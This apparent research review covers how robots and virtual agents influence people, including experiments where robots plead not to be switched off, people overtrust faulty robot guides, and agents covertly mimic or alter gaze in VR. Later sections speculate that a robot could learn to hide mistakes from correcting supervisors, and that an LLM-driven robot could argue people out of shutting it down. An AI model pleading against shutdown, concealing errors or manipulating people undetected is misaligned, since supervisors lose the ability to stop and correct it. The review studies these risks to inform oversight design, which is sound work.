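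People generally complied more with robots that were more sociable or gave negative feedback, but making a robot more humanlike did not reliably help. In one experiment, a more humanlike robot provoked reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to threaten one's freedom to choose. Persuasion techniques borrowed from human psychology had mixed results, although some worked for robots, such as returning favours and making a small request before a large one.

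Some of this inconsistency comes from the details of the robots' behaviour. Three experiments adapted Solomon Asch's test, in which people must decide whether to go along with a group that gives wrong answers. The earliest, by Brandstetter and colleagues in 2014, found no significant pressure from a group of robots. Two later versions found such pressure, one with robots that behaved in synchrony and one with a group of both robots and people. "Peer pressure from robots" is therefore too vague to predict a result, and labels such as "friendly" or "attentive" probably are too.

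Most of the early experiments used artificial tasks, such as survival games or mixing a drink for an alien. In 87% of the experiments with a live robot, people met it in a laboratory, generally with a hidden operator. An operator can make a robot seem more capable than its software allows, which makes these studies more relevant to current systems than if the robots had acted on their own. But an operator follows a protocol, whereas a language model composes its sentences during the conversation.

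### Robots that run on language models

In *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*, Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025) connected the humanoid robot Pepper to GPT-4 Turbo. The model generated Pepper's words and selected its gestures from a library that included "bow", "explain" and "wink". Twelve people each divided 100 Swiss francs among invented charities, 20 school lessons among subjects, and 400 grams of food among ingredients. After each task, Pepper argued for the option that had received the least, and the person could revise the division.

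People followed 22 of Pepper's 36 suggestions (61%). They agreed most often about food (9 of 12) and least often about charities (6 of 12). Pepper usually asked for something small, such as moving 10 francs, and it complimented people whether or not they agreed. One participant followed all three of the robot's suggestions but said in the interview that it was not persuasive at all.

The researchers drew no statistical conclusions, because they had only 12 participants. The 36 attempts all came from these 12 people, so the results are not independent. The study also had no control condition in which people revised a decision without hearing Pepper's arguments, so it cannot show how many would have changed their minds anyway. Such changes are quite likely here, since the smallest share has more room to grow than to shrink.

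Pepper wore a jacket and glasses for some participants, and for some of those the model also received a description of its clothes and its role as an adviser. Each version of the robot met only four people, too few to settle which was most persuasive, and the best version differed by measure. The dressed Pepper with the description got the most agreements (9 out of 12), compared with 7 for the dressed Pepper without it and 6 for the undressed one. But people moved the largest share of resources for the undressed Pepper (46%, compared with 37% and 22% for the dressed versions), possibly because of two unusual participants.

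The pilot is more useful as a description of how such a robot behaves. Pepper's instructions were to keep arguing without compromise. In one conversation it persisted after two clear refusals, and in two others it stopped trying to persuade the person, even when asked for its opinion. It therefore put more pressure on some people than on others under the same instructions, which a scripted robot would not do. Speech recognition got at least one word wrong in 39% of the inputs, but people often didn't notice because the reply still made sense.

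Participants liked the gestures, and several said they made Pepper seem more human. But every version of Pepper gestured, so the pilot doesn't show whether the gestures changed any decisions.

Larger experiments with language models are easier to run without a robot. The 113-person experiment by Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel used only text. Even some VR experiments leave out the body on purpose. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 people wore headsets and argued aloud with a chatbot. The researchers gave it no avatar because they expected a visible figure to add "noise" to people's judgements of the conversation. After two of the four conversations, the experimenter told participants that the chatbot would now read their heart rate and pupil size. Everyone heard this at the same point, so any difference between the conversations before and after the announcement could also be due to their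 order.

The social reactions that these researchers treated as noise are part of an embodied agent's influence, so they need to be measured too. Leaving out the body still makes sense when studying sensing or argument.

### Does a body add influence?

Results are mixed on whether physical robots persuade people better than virtual agents that also have a face and a body, and a figure on a screen can sometimes be as effective. People who study robots often assume that physical presence makes advice more effective. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites three studies to support its claim that people comply more with physical robots than with disembodied agents.

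*Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, pooled experiments that compared a physical robot with a version of the same robot on a screen or in VR. It found no significant difference in how humanlike the robot seemed, in social presence or in engagement, measured, for example, by how long people looked at the robot. Each average drew on only 9 to 11 studies. For social presence, the likely range of the correlation ran from −0.41 to 0.16, wide enough to include a medium-sized effect. The range for the four VR studies of presence was even wider, from −0.45 to 0.45.

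A null result like this does not show that physical and virtual robots are equivalent. The individual studies' results also varied more than chance would explain, so physical presence may matter for some tasks and not for others. An earlier meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues did find an advantage for physical robots on objective measures. Esterwood and colleagues did not analyse persuasion, so their results are relevant to it only if presence and engagement lead to influence.

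Fox and colleagues (2015) pooled 32 studies in which people met a virtual figure, and found that people responded more strongly when they believed that a person controlled it than when they believed that a computer did. This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that people align with an agent as readily as with a human, for example by taking its advice, even though they treat agents less generously. The results may differ partly because Zhou and colleagues compared agents only with humans who performed equally well. If both results are right, telling people that a figure is an AI may make them less kind to it without making them much less likely to follow its advice.

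*Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality* (Lim, Schmälzle and Bente, 2024) compared a language model that had a body with one that did not. Sixty people talked about health with a coach that ran on GPT-4. Forty met the coach in VR as a seated figure that spoke, moved its lips and followed them with its eyes, and the other 20 typed to it in a chat window. In both cases, the same instructions told the coach to act like a human, share stories as if it were one and never say that it was an AI.

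The VR coach felt more present than the text coach. On a five-point scale, the sense of being in the same place as the coach averaged 3.49 in VR and 2.58 in text, while social presence averaged 3.16 and 2.81. Lim and colleagues then offered everyone a choice of snacks, apparently as a thank-you, and noted whether they picked a healthy one. This was a good test of influence because people didn't know it was a test. But the researchers analysed the choice only within the VR groups, to see whether a coach of the participant's own gender worked better. It did not, and if anything the trend ran the other way. They reported no comparison between snack choices after VR and after text, which could have shown whether the body changed behaviour.

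The VR headset also recorded where people looked. Men spent more of the conversation looking at a female coach than at a male one, although the coach's gender had no significant effect on how much participants liked the coach. A designer who wants attention could exploit this difference, and a survey asking people how much they liked the coach would not reveal it.

The persuasion study by Moore and colleagues tested both text and spoken conversations. GPT-5 argued against each person's starting opinion for four turns, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before, during and after the conversation. A control group gave the same ratings but chatted about something irrelevant, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Opinions moved significantly further toward the model's side than in the control group, among both the 32 people in the text group and the 24 in the audio group (p =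 0.002 for audio).

The result shows that GPT-5 can still persuade people when it speaks, but not that speaking makes it more persuasive. The researchers compared each of the two groups with the control group but not with each other, and their totals imply that the control group had only nine people. People in the audio group could read a transcript as they listened. A separate program turned GPT-5's text into speech, so GPT-5 had no direct control over its tone of voice.

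None of these comparisons changed the body alone and then measured a choice or a belief:

| Comparison | What else differed | Effect on choices or beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Text and voice (Moore and colleagues) | Speaking instead of typing; no body in either | Both persuaded people; not compared with each other |
| Text and VR (Lim and colleagues) | Voice, headset and virtual room | Not reported; VR felt more present |
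| Screen or VR and physical robot (Esterwood and colleagues) | Varied between studies | Not analysed; no clear difference in presence or engagement |

A body probably makes an agent feel more present than a chat window does, and a robot's nonverbal behaviour can change how much people comply. But an embodied agent may not persuade people better than a good text agent. Current language models are persuasive in text, so a body may add less to them than it did to the scripted robots of 2012. A headset or a slow robot could even distract people from a strong argument.

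### What short laboratory tasks leave out

Of the 39 studies of robots and health behaviour that Xu, Zhang and colleagues reviewed, 18 took place in a laboratory, and 14 of those consisted of a single session. Even in homes, schools and other everyday settings, 11 of 20 studies involved only one meeting. The reviewers warn that single-session studies cannot separate persuasion from novelty. A student who answers 130 questions for a robotic rolling table may do so because the experience is new, and might ignore the robot by the third week.

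Influence could also grow with time. A robot that sees the same person every day can learn which tone or posture works on that person, as in Rosenberg's loop, and the person may become attached to it. A single session is too short for either process to develop, and it doesn't show what happens to an opinion afterwards. Moore and colleagues tracked opinions turn by turn during conversations. About half of the people barely changed their opinion, while the rest changed theirs a lot early on and then partly changed back. Measuring only the early shift would therefore overestimate the final effect, and even the final rating was taken immediately after the conversation.

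Low stakes are another limitation. Participants lose nothing by giving invented money to an invented charity, so they may agree with a robot just to be pleasant or to finish sooner. People might resist harder if a robot pressed them to spend their savings, or they might give in more easily if they were lonely or ill. Laboratory experiments with students cannot show which is more likely.

Health studies also concentrate on influence that most people would welcome. Nearly all the techniques in Xu, Zhang and colleagues' review were positive, such as praise and encouragement, and only two of the 39 studies used negative feedback such as scolding. Thirteen studies tried to strengthen the robot's presence with cues such as gestures, eye contact or a closer approach, usually alongside other techniques. The longest study, in a rehabilitation centre, lasted between three and six months. It compared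 exercise with and without a robot, so it did not isolate the effect of any particular gesture.

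## Experiments on whether people correct or switch off a robot

Anyone who supervises a robot has to be willing to overrule it. The cues that make people comply with a robot's requests might also make them slower to stop it. Researchers have tested this since 2007 by having people switch a robot off, decide whether to follow its directions, or correct its movements. As in most of the persuasion experiments, the robots followed scripts or were controlled by hidden operators.

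### Switching off a robot that pleads

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a 38 cm robot with an animated, cat-like face. iCat gave either clever or poor suggestions, and it either asked politely to make one or insisted that it was its turn. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that switching iCat off would erase its memory and personality forever. When participants were told over a walkie-talkie to switch it off, iCat begged to stay on. The off switch was a dial that slowed the robot's speech as the person turned it.

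All 38 people in the analysis switched iCat off. They took 34.5 seconds on average when it had been clever and agreeable, but 11.8 seconds when it had been neither. Only eight people met the clever, agreeable version, and their times varied so much that the true average could plausibly lie between 15 and 54 seconds. Bartneck recalled in a KAZU radio report (2013) that some participants argued with the robot and apologised to it before they turned the dial. Though harmless in a board game, a 20-second delay could harm someone if a robot arm were pressing on their hand.

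Because iCat pleaded with every participant, the experiment can't show what effect the plea had. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) added a condition in which the robot didn't plead. The 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and playing a question game with Nao, the small humanoid. In the social version, Nao joked and talked about itself. For example, it told people who preferred pizza that it had once eaten one as big as itself. In the functional version, it recorded the answer and moved on.

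The experimenter then said over a loudspeaker, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." Nao cried out to 43 of the participants, "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not "brighten up again". Thirteen of them left it on. Nao stayed silent for the other 42, and one of them left it on. The breakdown below combines that total with the group sizes and approximate shares in The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018).

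| Earlier conversation | At the end | Left the robot on | Average hesitation before switching off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | Plea | 5 of 21 | 6.2 seconds |
| Functional | Plea | 8 of 22 | 14.4 seconds |
| Social | Silence | 0 | 5.1 seconds |
| Functional | Silence | 1 | 4.3 seconds |

The plea had a clear effect on whether people left Nao on, while the style of the earlier conversation had no significant effect. Of the 14 people who left it on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had simply had a free choice, two wanted to see whether it would go on interacting, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the plea. (Some gave more than one reason.)

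### Why the businesslike robot delayed people longest

In Horstmann and colleagues' experiment, people hesitated longest before switching off a businesslike robot that suddenly pleaded to stay on. The researchers had expected the friendly robot to be the hardest to switch off. They suggest that the businesslike robot's plea contradicted people's impression of a machine without feelings, so people needed time to make sense of it. The friendly robot had already spent ten minutes telling jokes and personal stories, so its plea needed less explaining.

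The stress results fit this account. People liked the functional robot less, and those who liked the robot less reported less stress afterwards, so the long delay was probably not a sign of distress. But the researchers did not measure surprise or confusion directly, and curiosity could also explain the delay. The plea significantly slowed only people who were keen on technology, and they may just have waited to see what Nao would do next.

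The 14.4-second average is also less reliable than it looks. It leaves out the eight people who never pressed the button. The standard deviation (15.4 seconds) is larger than the average, and nobody can hesitate for less than zero seconds, so a few very slow people must have pulled the average up.

Even so, the result weakens the case for relying on a plain manner to make a robot easy to stop. A single emotional sentence delayed people, and it may have worked better because nothing before it had made them wary.

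The off button was also hard to use. Nao gave a status report if someone pressed the button briefly and shut down only if they held it. Of the 71 people who tried to switch it off, 35 needed more than one attempt and 11 needed the experimenter's help. A clearer button might have improved their control of the robot as much as a less emotional script would have.

The experimenter had only offered the option of switching Nao off, so people who left it on defied no one. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024), the experimenter instead told 106 people at the start to switch the robot off when they finished, and at the end the robot asked them not to. A third of them left it on. People were more likely to leave it on if they had positive attitudes toward robots or if the request made them tense. Participants who had been in charge of the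 robot refused its request faster than others did.

Everyone in that experiment heard the request, so it does not show how many people would have left a silent robot on. Horstmann and colleagues' result suggests very few would have. It is less clear why everyone switched iCat off while a third of Őrsi and colleagues' participants disobeyed. The timing may explain the difference, because iCat's players received the order just before the plea, whereas the other participants had to remember an earlier instruction. None of the three experiments gave people a pressing reason to switch the robot off, such as a dangerous fault. A supervisor with such a reason might ignore the plea.

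### Separating the plea from the body

Horstmann and colleagues randomly assigned who heard the plea, so their experiment isolates its effect. But every participant met the same Nao, with the same face, gestures and voice, so the experiment can't show whether the body mattered. The same words from a loudspeaker or in a chat window might have worked just as well. Testing this would require delivering the plea through a robot, a loudspeaker and a screen, and comparing each with the same device without the plea.

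The nearest attempt to test the effect of a robot's body is *Does The Design Of A Robot Influence Its Animacy and Perceived Intelligence?* (Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues, 2009). In the study, 62 students in Kyoto played Mastermind with either iCat or Robovie II, a 114 cm robot with movable arms. Both robots spoke the same lines, including a plea not to be switched off. People's hesitation to switch the robot off did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.48), although they looked at iCat more and thought Robovie more intelligent. This counts against the idea that a robot with a more humanlike body is much harder to switch off. The study can't show whether having a body matters at all, because both groups faced a physical robot that moved and talked.

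A robot's movements can affect people even when it doesn't speak. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) used an industrial arm with no face or voice. Forty students sorted screws for about two minutes while a hidden operator made the arm lean in and seem to watch. The researcher then asked each student to switch it off to "prevent overheating". For half the students, all the motors cut out at once, as they do on most robots, and the arm collapsed. For the others, it folded slowly inward before the power went off.

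Seventeen of the 20 students who saw the collapse described it in negative terms such as "dying", compared with three of the 20 who saw the arm fold. The movement came after the button press, so it could not have influenced the decision to press. Watching a robot "die" might make a supervisor reluctant to press the button again, but Oberlender and Erel did not test this.

The proposed remedy, a gentler shutdown, could also make people more reluctant to switch the robot off. Students who saw the arm fold rated it as more likeable, more intelligent and more alive, and people had hesitated longest to switch off the iCat when it was clever and agreeable. A designer who wants robots to be easy to stop should therefore measure how quickly people switch them off the second and third time, as well as how they feel about doing so.

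### Following a robot that has already made mistakes

People can also fail to overrule a robot because they still trust it after it has made mistakes. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot led each participant to a meeting room, and for half of them it performed badly on the way. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how it entered the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, lit with red lights, pointing its arms toward an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had come in through.

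All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it get lost. With so few people, the true rate after such a failure could be as low as about 75%, but even that would be high. In small additional tests, people began to question the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some followed its directions toward a dark room blocked by furniture.

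The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. This seems to conflict with Saunderson and Nejat's finding that people prefer to follow a robot that acts as a peer, though their memory task was very different from a smoke-filled corridor. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports other explanations that the researchers considered. Participants may have known that they were safe, been polite, or thought that following the robot was part of the experiment. If so, the study overstates how much people would trust a faulty robot in a real fire.

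The same team had found the opposite in experiments on a computer screen. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), submitted a year before the fire study appeared, describes how people recruited online moved through a virtual maze against the clock. In each of two rounds, they chose whether to use a robot guide. When the guide took a roundabout route or stopped in the wrong corner, self-reported trust fell by 53%, and most people who no longer trusted it chose to go without it.

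Real or perceived danger may explain the difference. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that frightened people may hand responsibility to the robot. But the maze experiment also paused to ask people whether they wanted the robot's help again, which invited them to think about its record, whereas in the corridor the robot just pointed. Supervisors might therefore notice more failures if the system regularly asks them to confirm or reject its guidance than if they just follow along.

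Later work has not settled the matter, and by 2021 no independent team had repeated the 2016 result. In the review *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) knew of only one other team that had tested a physical robot in an evacuation with people, and about 12% of evacuees followed that robot. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that in simulations people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. In a virtual experiment that Wagner describes, compliance depended on how the robots used their bodies. Significantly more people followed a robot that led them all the way to the exit than followed a chain of stationary robots pointing the way.

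### Corrections as training data

Many robots are meant to learn from the people who supervise them. When a person pushes a robot's arm onto a different path, the learning software treats the original movement as a mistake, and it may treat a movement as correct if nobody intervenes. If the robot's behaviour affects when people intervene, it therefore also affects what the robot learns.

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to each supervise 64 attempts by a robot arm to place coloured shapes in matching holes. The competent version of the arm was set to succeed in 75% of attempts and the incompetent version in 25%. The arm moved directly, legibly (exaggerating its path so that an observer could tell early where it was heading) or illegibly (heading first toward the wrong targets). Participants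 believed that the arm was learning from them, but it followed preset paths.

The researchers report that people failed to correct 11.3% of the incompetent robot's failures but only 2.8% of the competent robot's. They had expected the opposite, that people would trust the competent robot and so miss more of its mistakes. They attribute the result to people holding a competent robot to a high standard and giving an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

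However, the published percentages are inconsistent. The incompetent robot was set to fail in 48 of 64 attempts. If people missed 11.3% of those failures, they left about five uncorrected. They also left at most 16 successes uncorrected, so failures should make up roughly a quarter or more of the uncorrected attempts. The reported share is 4.1%, and variation between participants can't explain so large a gap.

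The numbers fit if the paper swapped the labels of these two measures. People would then have missed 4.1% of the incompetent robot's failures and 7.1% of the competent robot's, as the researchers had expected. The paper also reports more unnecessary corrections of the competent robot (9.8% against 2.0%). If a similar swap happened here, these figures are shares of all corrections, and they differ largely because a robot that usually succeeds gives people more successes to interrupt. Until someone rechecks the data, the claim that people are more lenient with a bad robot is unreliable.

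The results on timing do not depend on those labels. When the movement was direct or legible, people stepped in earlier with the competent robot, when about 15% of its path remained, than with the incompetent one, when about 4.5% remained. The incompetent robot therefore went further along wrong paths before anyone stopped it. Wang and colleagues advise that learning software should give less weight to what such a robot did before a correction, and more to the path the person showed it.

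A robot's record thus affects how people teach it, but the evidence that its style of movement does so is weaker. Legibility had no significant effect on how accurately people judged when to intervene, though with only ten people in each combination, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Legibility did affect the quality of some corrections. People who pushed harder generally placed the shape more precisely, but this link was weaker when an incompetent robot moved legibly than when it moved directly.

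In principle, a robot trained to avoid corrections could learn movements that hide its mistakes until it is too late to intervene, much as the invented sales agent learned to lean in. The illegible arm gave people similarly late warning, and their judgments of it were not significantly less accurate. But its paths were fixed in advance, and a trained robot might hide its mistakes more effectively.

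### Robots that can argue back

There appears to be no published experiment in which people switch off or correct a robot that runs on a language model. The two experiments from 2025 used a hidden operator and preset paths instead. Other studies test whether robot models stop safely when told to, but not whether people would give the order.

Older experiments may underestimate how well a robot can talk people out of switching it off. Nao made one fixed plea, whereas the GPT-4 version of Pepper in Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues' pilot once kept arguing after two clear refusals. A robot like that could answer each reason a supervisor gave for shutting it down. But people who talk to chatbots every day may find a pleading machine less surprising than students did in 2018, and surprise may have caused much of the delay in switching Nao off.

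## Virtual reality experiments on copied and altered movement

In VR, software draws every body, so it can show a movement that nobody made or show each viewer a different one, whereas everyone in a room with a robot sees it make the same movement. Since the early 2000s, researchers have used this to copy or alter people's movements and measure the effect on persuasion, trust and conversation.

### A different picture for each viewer

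A shared virtual world sends a small stream of numbers describing what each person's head, hands and face are doing, rather than a picture of the person, as a video call does. Bailenson explains in *Transformed Social Interaction in Collaborative Virtual Environments* that each participant's own computer uses these numbers to draw the scene about 60 times a second. The drawing doesn't have to match the numbers, so software can change a glance or a smile, and can show two viewers different versions at the same moment.

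*Transformed Social Interaction* (Bailenson, Beall and colleagues, 2004) defines its title term as filtering or modifying people's behaviour while they interact, so that what others see differs from what the person did. For example, a speaker who looks at one listener for 70% of a face-to-face conversation can look at another for at most 30%, but in VR both listeners can see the speaker looking at them for most of it. A speaker can also appear to look at the floor while watching one listener's every move, much like Danaher's robot with its painted eyes turned away.

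People also manage their appearance face to face, with makeup or a forced smile, but everyone present sees the same face. In VR, the software can show each visitor a different version of it, which makes oversight harder. A recording of what one visitor saw doesn't show what the others saw, so a reviewer would need a record of every visitor's view.

In a 2005 experiment by Bailenson, Beall and colleagues, a presenter read a persuasive passage to two listeners. In one condition, software overrode the presenter's real head movements so that the presenter appeared to look straight at both listeners at once. Women agreed with the passage more in this condition than under other gaze conditions. Bailenson reports that across three studies with this set-up, no listener detected the false gaze, and listeners looked back at the presenter more often. A virtual agent has no real gaze, so it could look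 at everyone at once without misrepresenting where it was looking.

The 2004 paper also describes labels, visible only to the persuader, that float above people's heads with notes such as "doesn't respond well to prolonged mutual gaze". It suggests hiring human assistants to keep up a separate performance for each listener, because software that could follow a conversation and respond with believable gestures might be many years off. Language models have since made such software much more feasible.

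### An agent that copies its listener

People often copy each other's postures and gestures without noticing, and they tend to like those who copy them. Psychologists call this the chameleon effect. Bailenson and Yee's *Digital chameleons* (2005) tested whether people would also like a simple program more if it copied them.

*Mimicry the best form of flattery for computers too* (Jarrett, 2005) describes how 69 students wore a headset that showed the head and shoulders of a virtual agent, which talked for 195 seconds about a proposed campus security policy. For half of the students, the agent repeated their head movements four seconds later. For the rest, it replayed the previous student's movements, which looked just as natural but were unrelated to the current student's.

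Students found the copying agent more persuasive and likeable, although they knew it was a computer program. They also looked at it more. The evidence of persuasion came from a questionnaire they answered straight after the talk. It shows that mimicry affected their opinions, but not that they would have acted on those opinions, such as by signing a petition for the policy.

Eight of the 69 students noticed the mimicry, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Only about 35 students were mimicked, so nearly one in four of those noticed. Excluding the students who noticed could also have exaggerated the benefit of mimicry. If people who catch an agent copying them like it less, the exclusion removed low ratings from the mimicry group only.

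People find mimicry hard to spot even when looking for it. In a pilot study that Bailenson and colleagues reported in 2004, 41 students each met two virtual figures that could only move their heads. Another student controlled one figure, and the other copied the participant's own movements after a delay of one to eight seconds. Although the researchers told the students about the copying, the students picked out the human-controlled figure only 66% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They did worse when the delay was longer than one second.

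A later version restricted the figures to a single kind of head movement. *Detecting digital chameleons* (Bailenson, Yee and colleagues, 2008) reports that people then did significantly worse than chance, so they tended to mistake the copying program for the person. Neither test allowed speech, so the result doesn't show that mimicry makes a talking agent pass as human.

### Attempts to repeat the result

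Later studies have often failed to find the same benefits. *Insights From a Study on Subtle Mimicry in Human-Agent Interaction* (Ungruh, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) cites two experiments with conflicting results that Hale and Hamilton published in 2016.

In Hale and Hamilton's first experiment, participants took turns describing photographs with two life-sized virtual agents on a projector screen. One agent mirrored their head and torso movements after one or three seconds, and the other made prerecorded movements. The 50 people in the analysis rated rapport higher with the agent that copied them (p = 0.02). But mimicry had no significant effect on trust, on how similar the agent seemed, or on how smoothly the conversation went. The researchers compared five ratings. If mimicry affected none of them and the ratings were independent, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one would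 reach p = 0.02.

The researchers preregistered the second experiment, committing to a method of analysis before they collected the data. Forty people of European or East Asian background met four agents, two of which copied their movements three seconds later. Mimicry did not significantly change liking, rapport or trust, and it did not make people follow an agent's advice more often when finding their way through a virtual maze. The rapport data were almost four times as likely if mimicry had no effect as if it had one.

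Hale and Hamilton gave the second experiment more weight and concluded that the first result may have been a false positive. They had calculated that 40 people would give them a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the first one. They could still have missed a much smaller effect, and small studies often overestimate the effects they find.

Other results are mixed. *Unpacking the Distinct Roles of Mimicry and Synchrony in Emotion Regulation*, a short review by Pruss, Alimardani and colleagues, describes a 2024 study in which people liked and trusted an agent more when it copied their smiles during storytelling. In a 2018 study, a virtual coach that copied head and body movements made people feel more comfortable, whether or not they had schizophrenia. A 2013 study found that mimicry increased trust in one game but not in another.

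Copying someone's choice of words has not worked more reliably. Ungruh and colleagues had 48 people interview agents that spoke either formally or informally. Most people preferred an agent whose style matched their own script, but matching did not increase rapport or make the agent seem more human. Only half of the participants saw an agent with a face, and the rest just heard a voice.

Pruss and colleagues point out that many of these experiments don't separate two explanations for why people like an agent that copies them. An agent that nods just after a person nods has made the same movement and has also responded at a relevant moment. People may like the responsiveness and not care about the resemblance. The comparison agent in Bailenson and Yee's experiment lacked both, since it replayed a stranger's movements. Pruss and colleagues planned an experiment with 80 students that would vary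 the form and the timing of a GPT-4o agent's movements separately.

Which behaviour to restrict depends partly on whether the benefit comes from timing or resemblance. If it comes from timing, an agent can gain influence just by appearing to listen, which most users would want it to do. People can't tell whether an agent has understood them from how closely its movements resemble theirs, yet the agent would still gain influence that way if resemblance produces the benefit.

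### Copying that backfires

Mimicry can also make people dislike an agent. *Extended Applications of Augmented Social Influence Through Imposed Synchrony*, by Liu, Sun and colleagues, cites earlier research finding that people often rate an agent as less friendly and less trustworthy when they notice it copying them than when the copying stays subtle. This doesn't prove that noticing causes the distrust, because researchers can't randomly choose who notices, and a suspicious person may both watch an agent more closely and trust it less.

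If noticing does cause distrust, an agent trained to win approval has a reason to make its mimicry hard to detect. This could be as easy as waiting longer before copying a movement. In Hale and Hamilton's first experiment, 11 of 36 people noticed the copying with a one-second delay, but only one of 26 did with a three-second delay. The longer delay didn't appear to weaken the effect on rapport, although that effect is itself doubtful. In the second experiment, eight of 48 people noticed the copying with a three-second delay, so a delay alone doesn't guarantee that people won't notice.

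The side to which an agent moves when it copies a person also seems to matter. If a person tilts their head to their right, an agent sitting opposite can mirror them by tilting its head to its own left, so that both heads lean toward the same side of the room. It can also copy them anatomically by tilting its head to its own right, so that the heads lean in opposite directions.

To compare these versions, researchers had 117 Dutch speakers talk for 10 to 15 minutes with a virtual agent called VIRTUO about groceries such as ketchup and cat food. VIRTUO either copied their head movements two seconds later, as a mirror would or anatomically, or replayed another participant's movements. A hidden experimenter pressed a button to advance its scripted lines. Participants then rated how likeable, friendly, funny, attractive and intelligent it was.

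People rated VIRTUO lower when it copied them anatomically than when it did not copy them (p = 0.04). They rated it highest when it mirrored them, but in the planned analysis these ratings were not significantly higher than when it did not copy them (p = 0.20). The experiment therefore gives more support for the harm from anatomical copying than for the original chameleon effect, but even a p-value of 0.04 is not strong evidence.

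Nobody reported noticing that VIRTUO was copying them. But in a second experiment that Bailenson and colleagues published in 2008, people were more likely to notice an agent that mirrored their head movements than one that copied them in the same direction relative to its own body. In software, the two can differ by a single minus sign. People seem to like mirroring better, so the version they prefer may also be easier to notice.

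### A counsellor that copies and converses

The early agents delivered fixed speeches, so experiments with them couldn't compare mimicry with a good reply. *Listening and Mirroring* (Gomez, Khan and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with a virtual counsellor that ran on GPT-4o mini. Twenty people each had four short conversations with it in VR, and it asked them two moderately personal questions in each.

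In half the conversations, the researchers instructed the counsellor to reflect what the person had said, acknowledge their feelings and use details from their answers. In the other half, they instructed it to be professional and focused on the task. In half of each group, the counsellor also copied the person's expressions and posture. A separate program, not the language model, controlled the copying.

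The program relied on sensors in the headset and a few simple rules:

| Cue | When the program detected it | What the counsellor did |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | The average reading for the two corners of the lips stayed above 0.05 for 30 frames in a row | Smiled |
| Lowered brow | The average reading for the brows stayed above 0.20 for 30 frames in a row, with no smile | Lowered its brow |
| Head tilt | The head tilted more than 10° from its starting position | After one second, began to tilt by the same angle, as a mirror would, up to 30° |
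| Slouch | The headset stayed below a set height, relative to its starting height, for 30 frames in a row | Changed to a slouched posture |

The 30-frame rule filtered out brief movements, such as mouth movements during speech. In tests, the counsellor began to copy a movement about two to four seconds after the person made it, a delay similar to those in earlier experiments.

The counsellor's words affected its empathy ratings more clearly than mimicry did. People rated its empathy at 51.3 when its words were attentive and 44.4 when they were neutral (p = 0.013), averaged across the conversations with and without mimicry. Mimicry raised the average rating only from 46.5 to 49.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The evidence that mimicry made the counsellor seem more human fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052), and mimicry had no detectable effect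 on how eerie it seemed.

Participants' comments help explain the difference. One wrote that the counsellor had used "specific words I used", which "made me feel seen". A reply like that shows that the counsellor has registered what someone said, whereas a copied head tilt shows only that it has registered a movement. After a neutral conversation, another participant complained that the counsellor seemed to want information for its own benefit. Some people liked its body language, but one found its first head movement "a bit eerie".

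The mimicry may also have been too weak or too rare to matter. Some participants never smiled, tilted their heads or slouched enough to trigger it. Several people said the counsellor interrupted them while they paused to think, which could have spoiled the impression that either kind of attention made. With only 20 participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

Gomez and colleagues also logged how long the counsellor copied each person. Among women, longer copying went with higher ratings for empathy and humanness. This evidence is weak because it comes from 16 conversations with eight women, and the analysis treated conversations with the same woman as independent. Women who enjoyed a conversation may have smiled more, which would have made the counsellor copy them more.

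The study measured impressions, not persuasion, so it can't show whether attentive words would also change decisions more than mimicry does. It does suggest that when an agent can converse, a good reply can matter more than a copied posture, which fits the finding that language models can persuade people through text alone. A designer who wanted a counsellor to seem caring would probably gain more by changing its instructions than by adding mimicry.

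### Blending one person's movements into another's

In the experiments so far, software changed how someone else appeared. It can also change a person's own avatar, the body they see as their own when they look down. People's movements tend to follow their avatar's. Liu and colleagues describe research in which people tried to draw straight lines while their avatar's hand moved in circles, and their real hands drifted into ellipses.

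Liu and colleagues used this idea in an experiment on what they call social leading. They paired up 42 people and randomly made one member of each pair the leader and the other the follower. Software blended the leader's movements into the follower's avatar at a ratio of 0.3. When the leader raised a hand, the follower's virtual hand rose slightly too, and when the leader walked, the follower's avatar shifted a little in the same direction. The pairs introduced themselves, held a debate and negotiated how to split some money.

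Leaders took 56.2% of the speaking time in the debate and spoke 54.4% of the words. They also revealed more about themselves in the introductions and contributed more ideas. Leaders saw their partners as more submissive than followers did, although both groups rated their own dominance about the same. No participant detected the manipulation.

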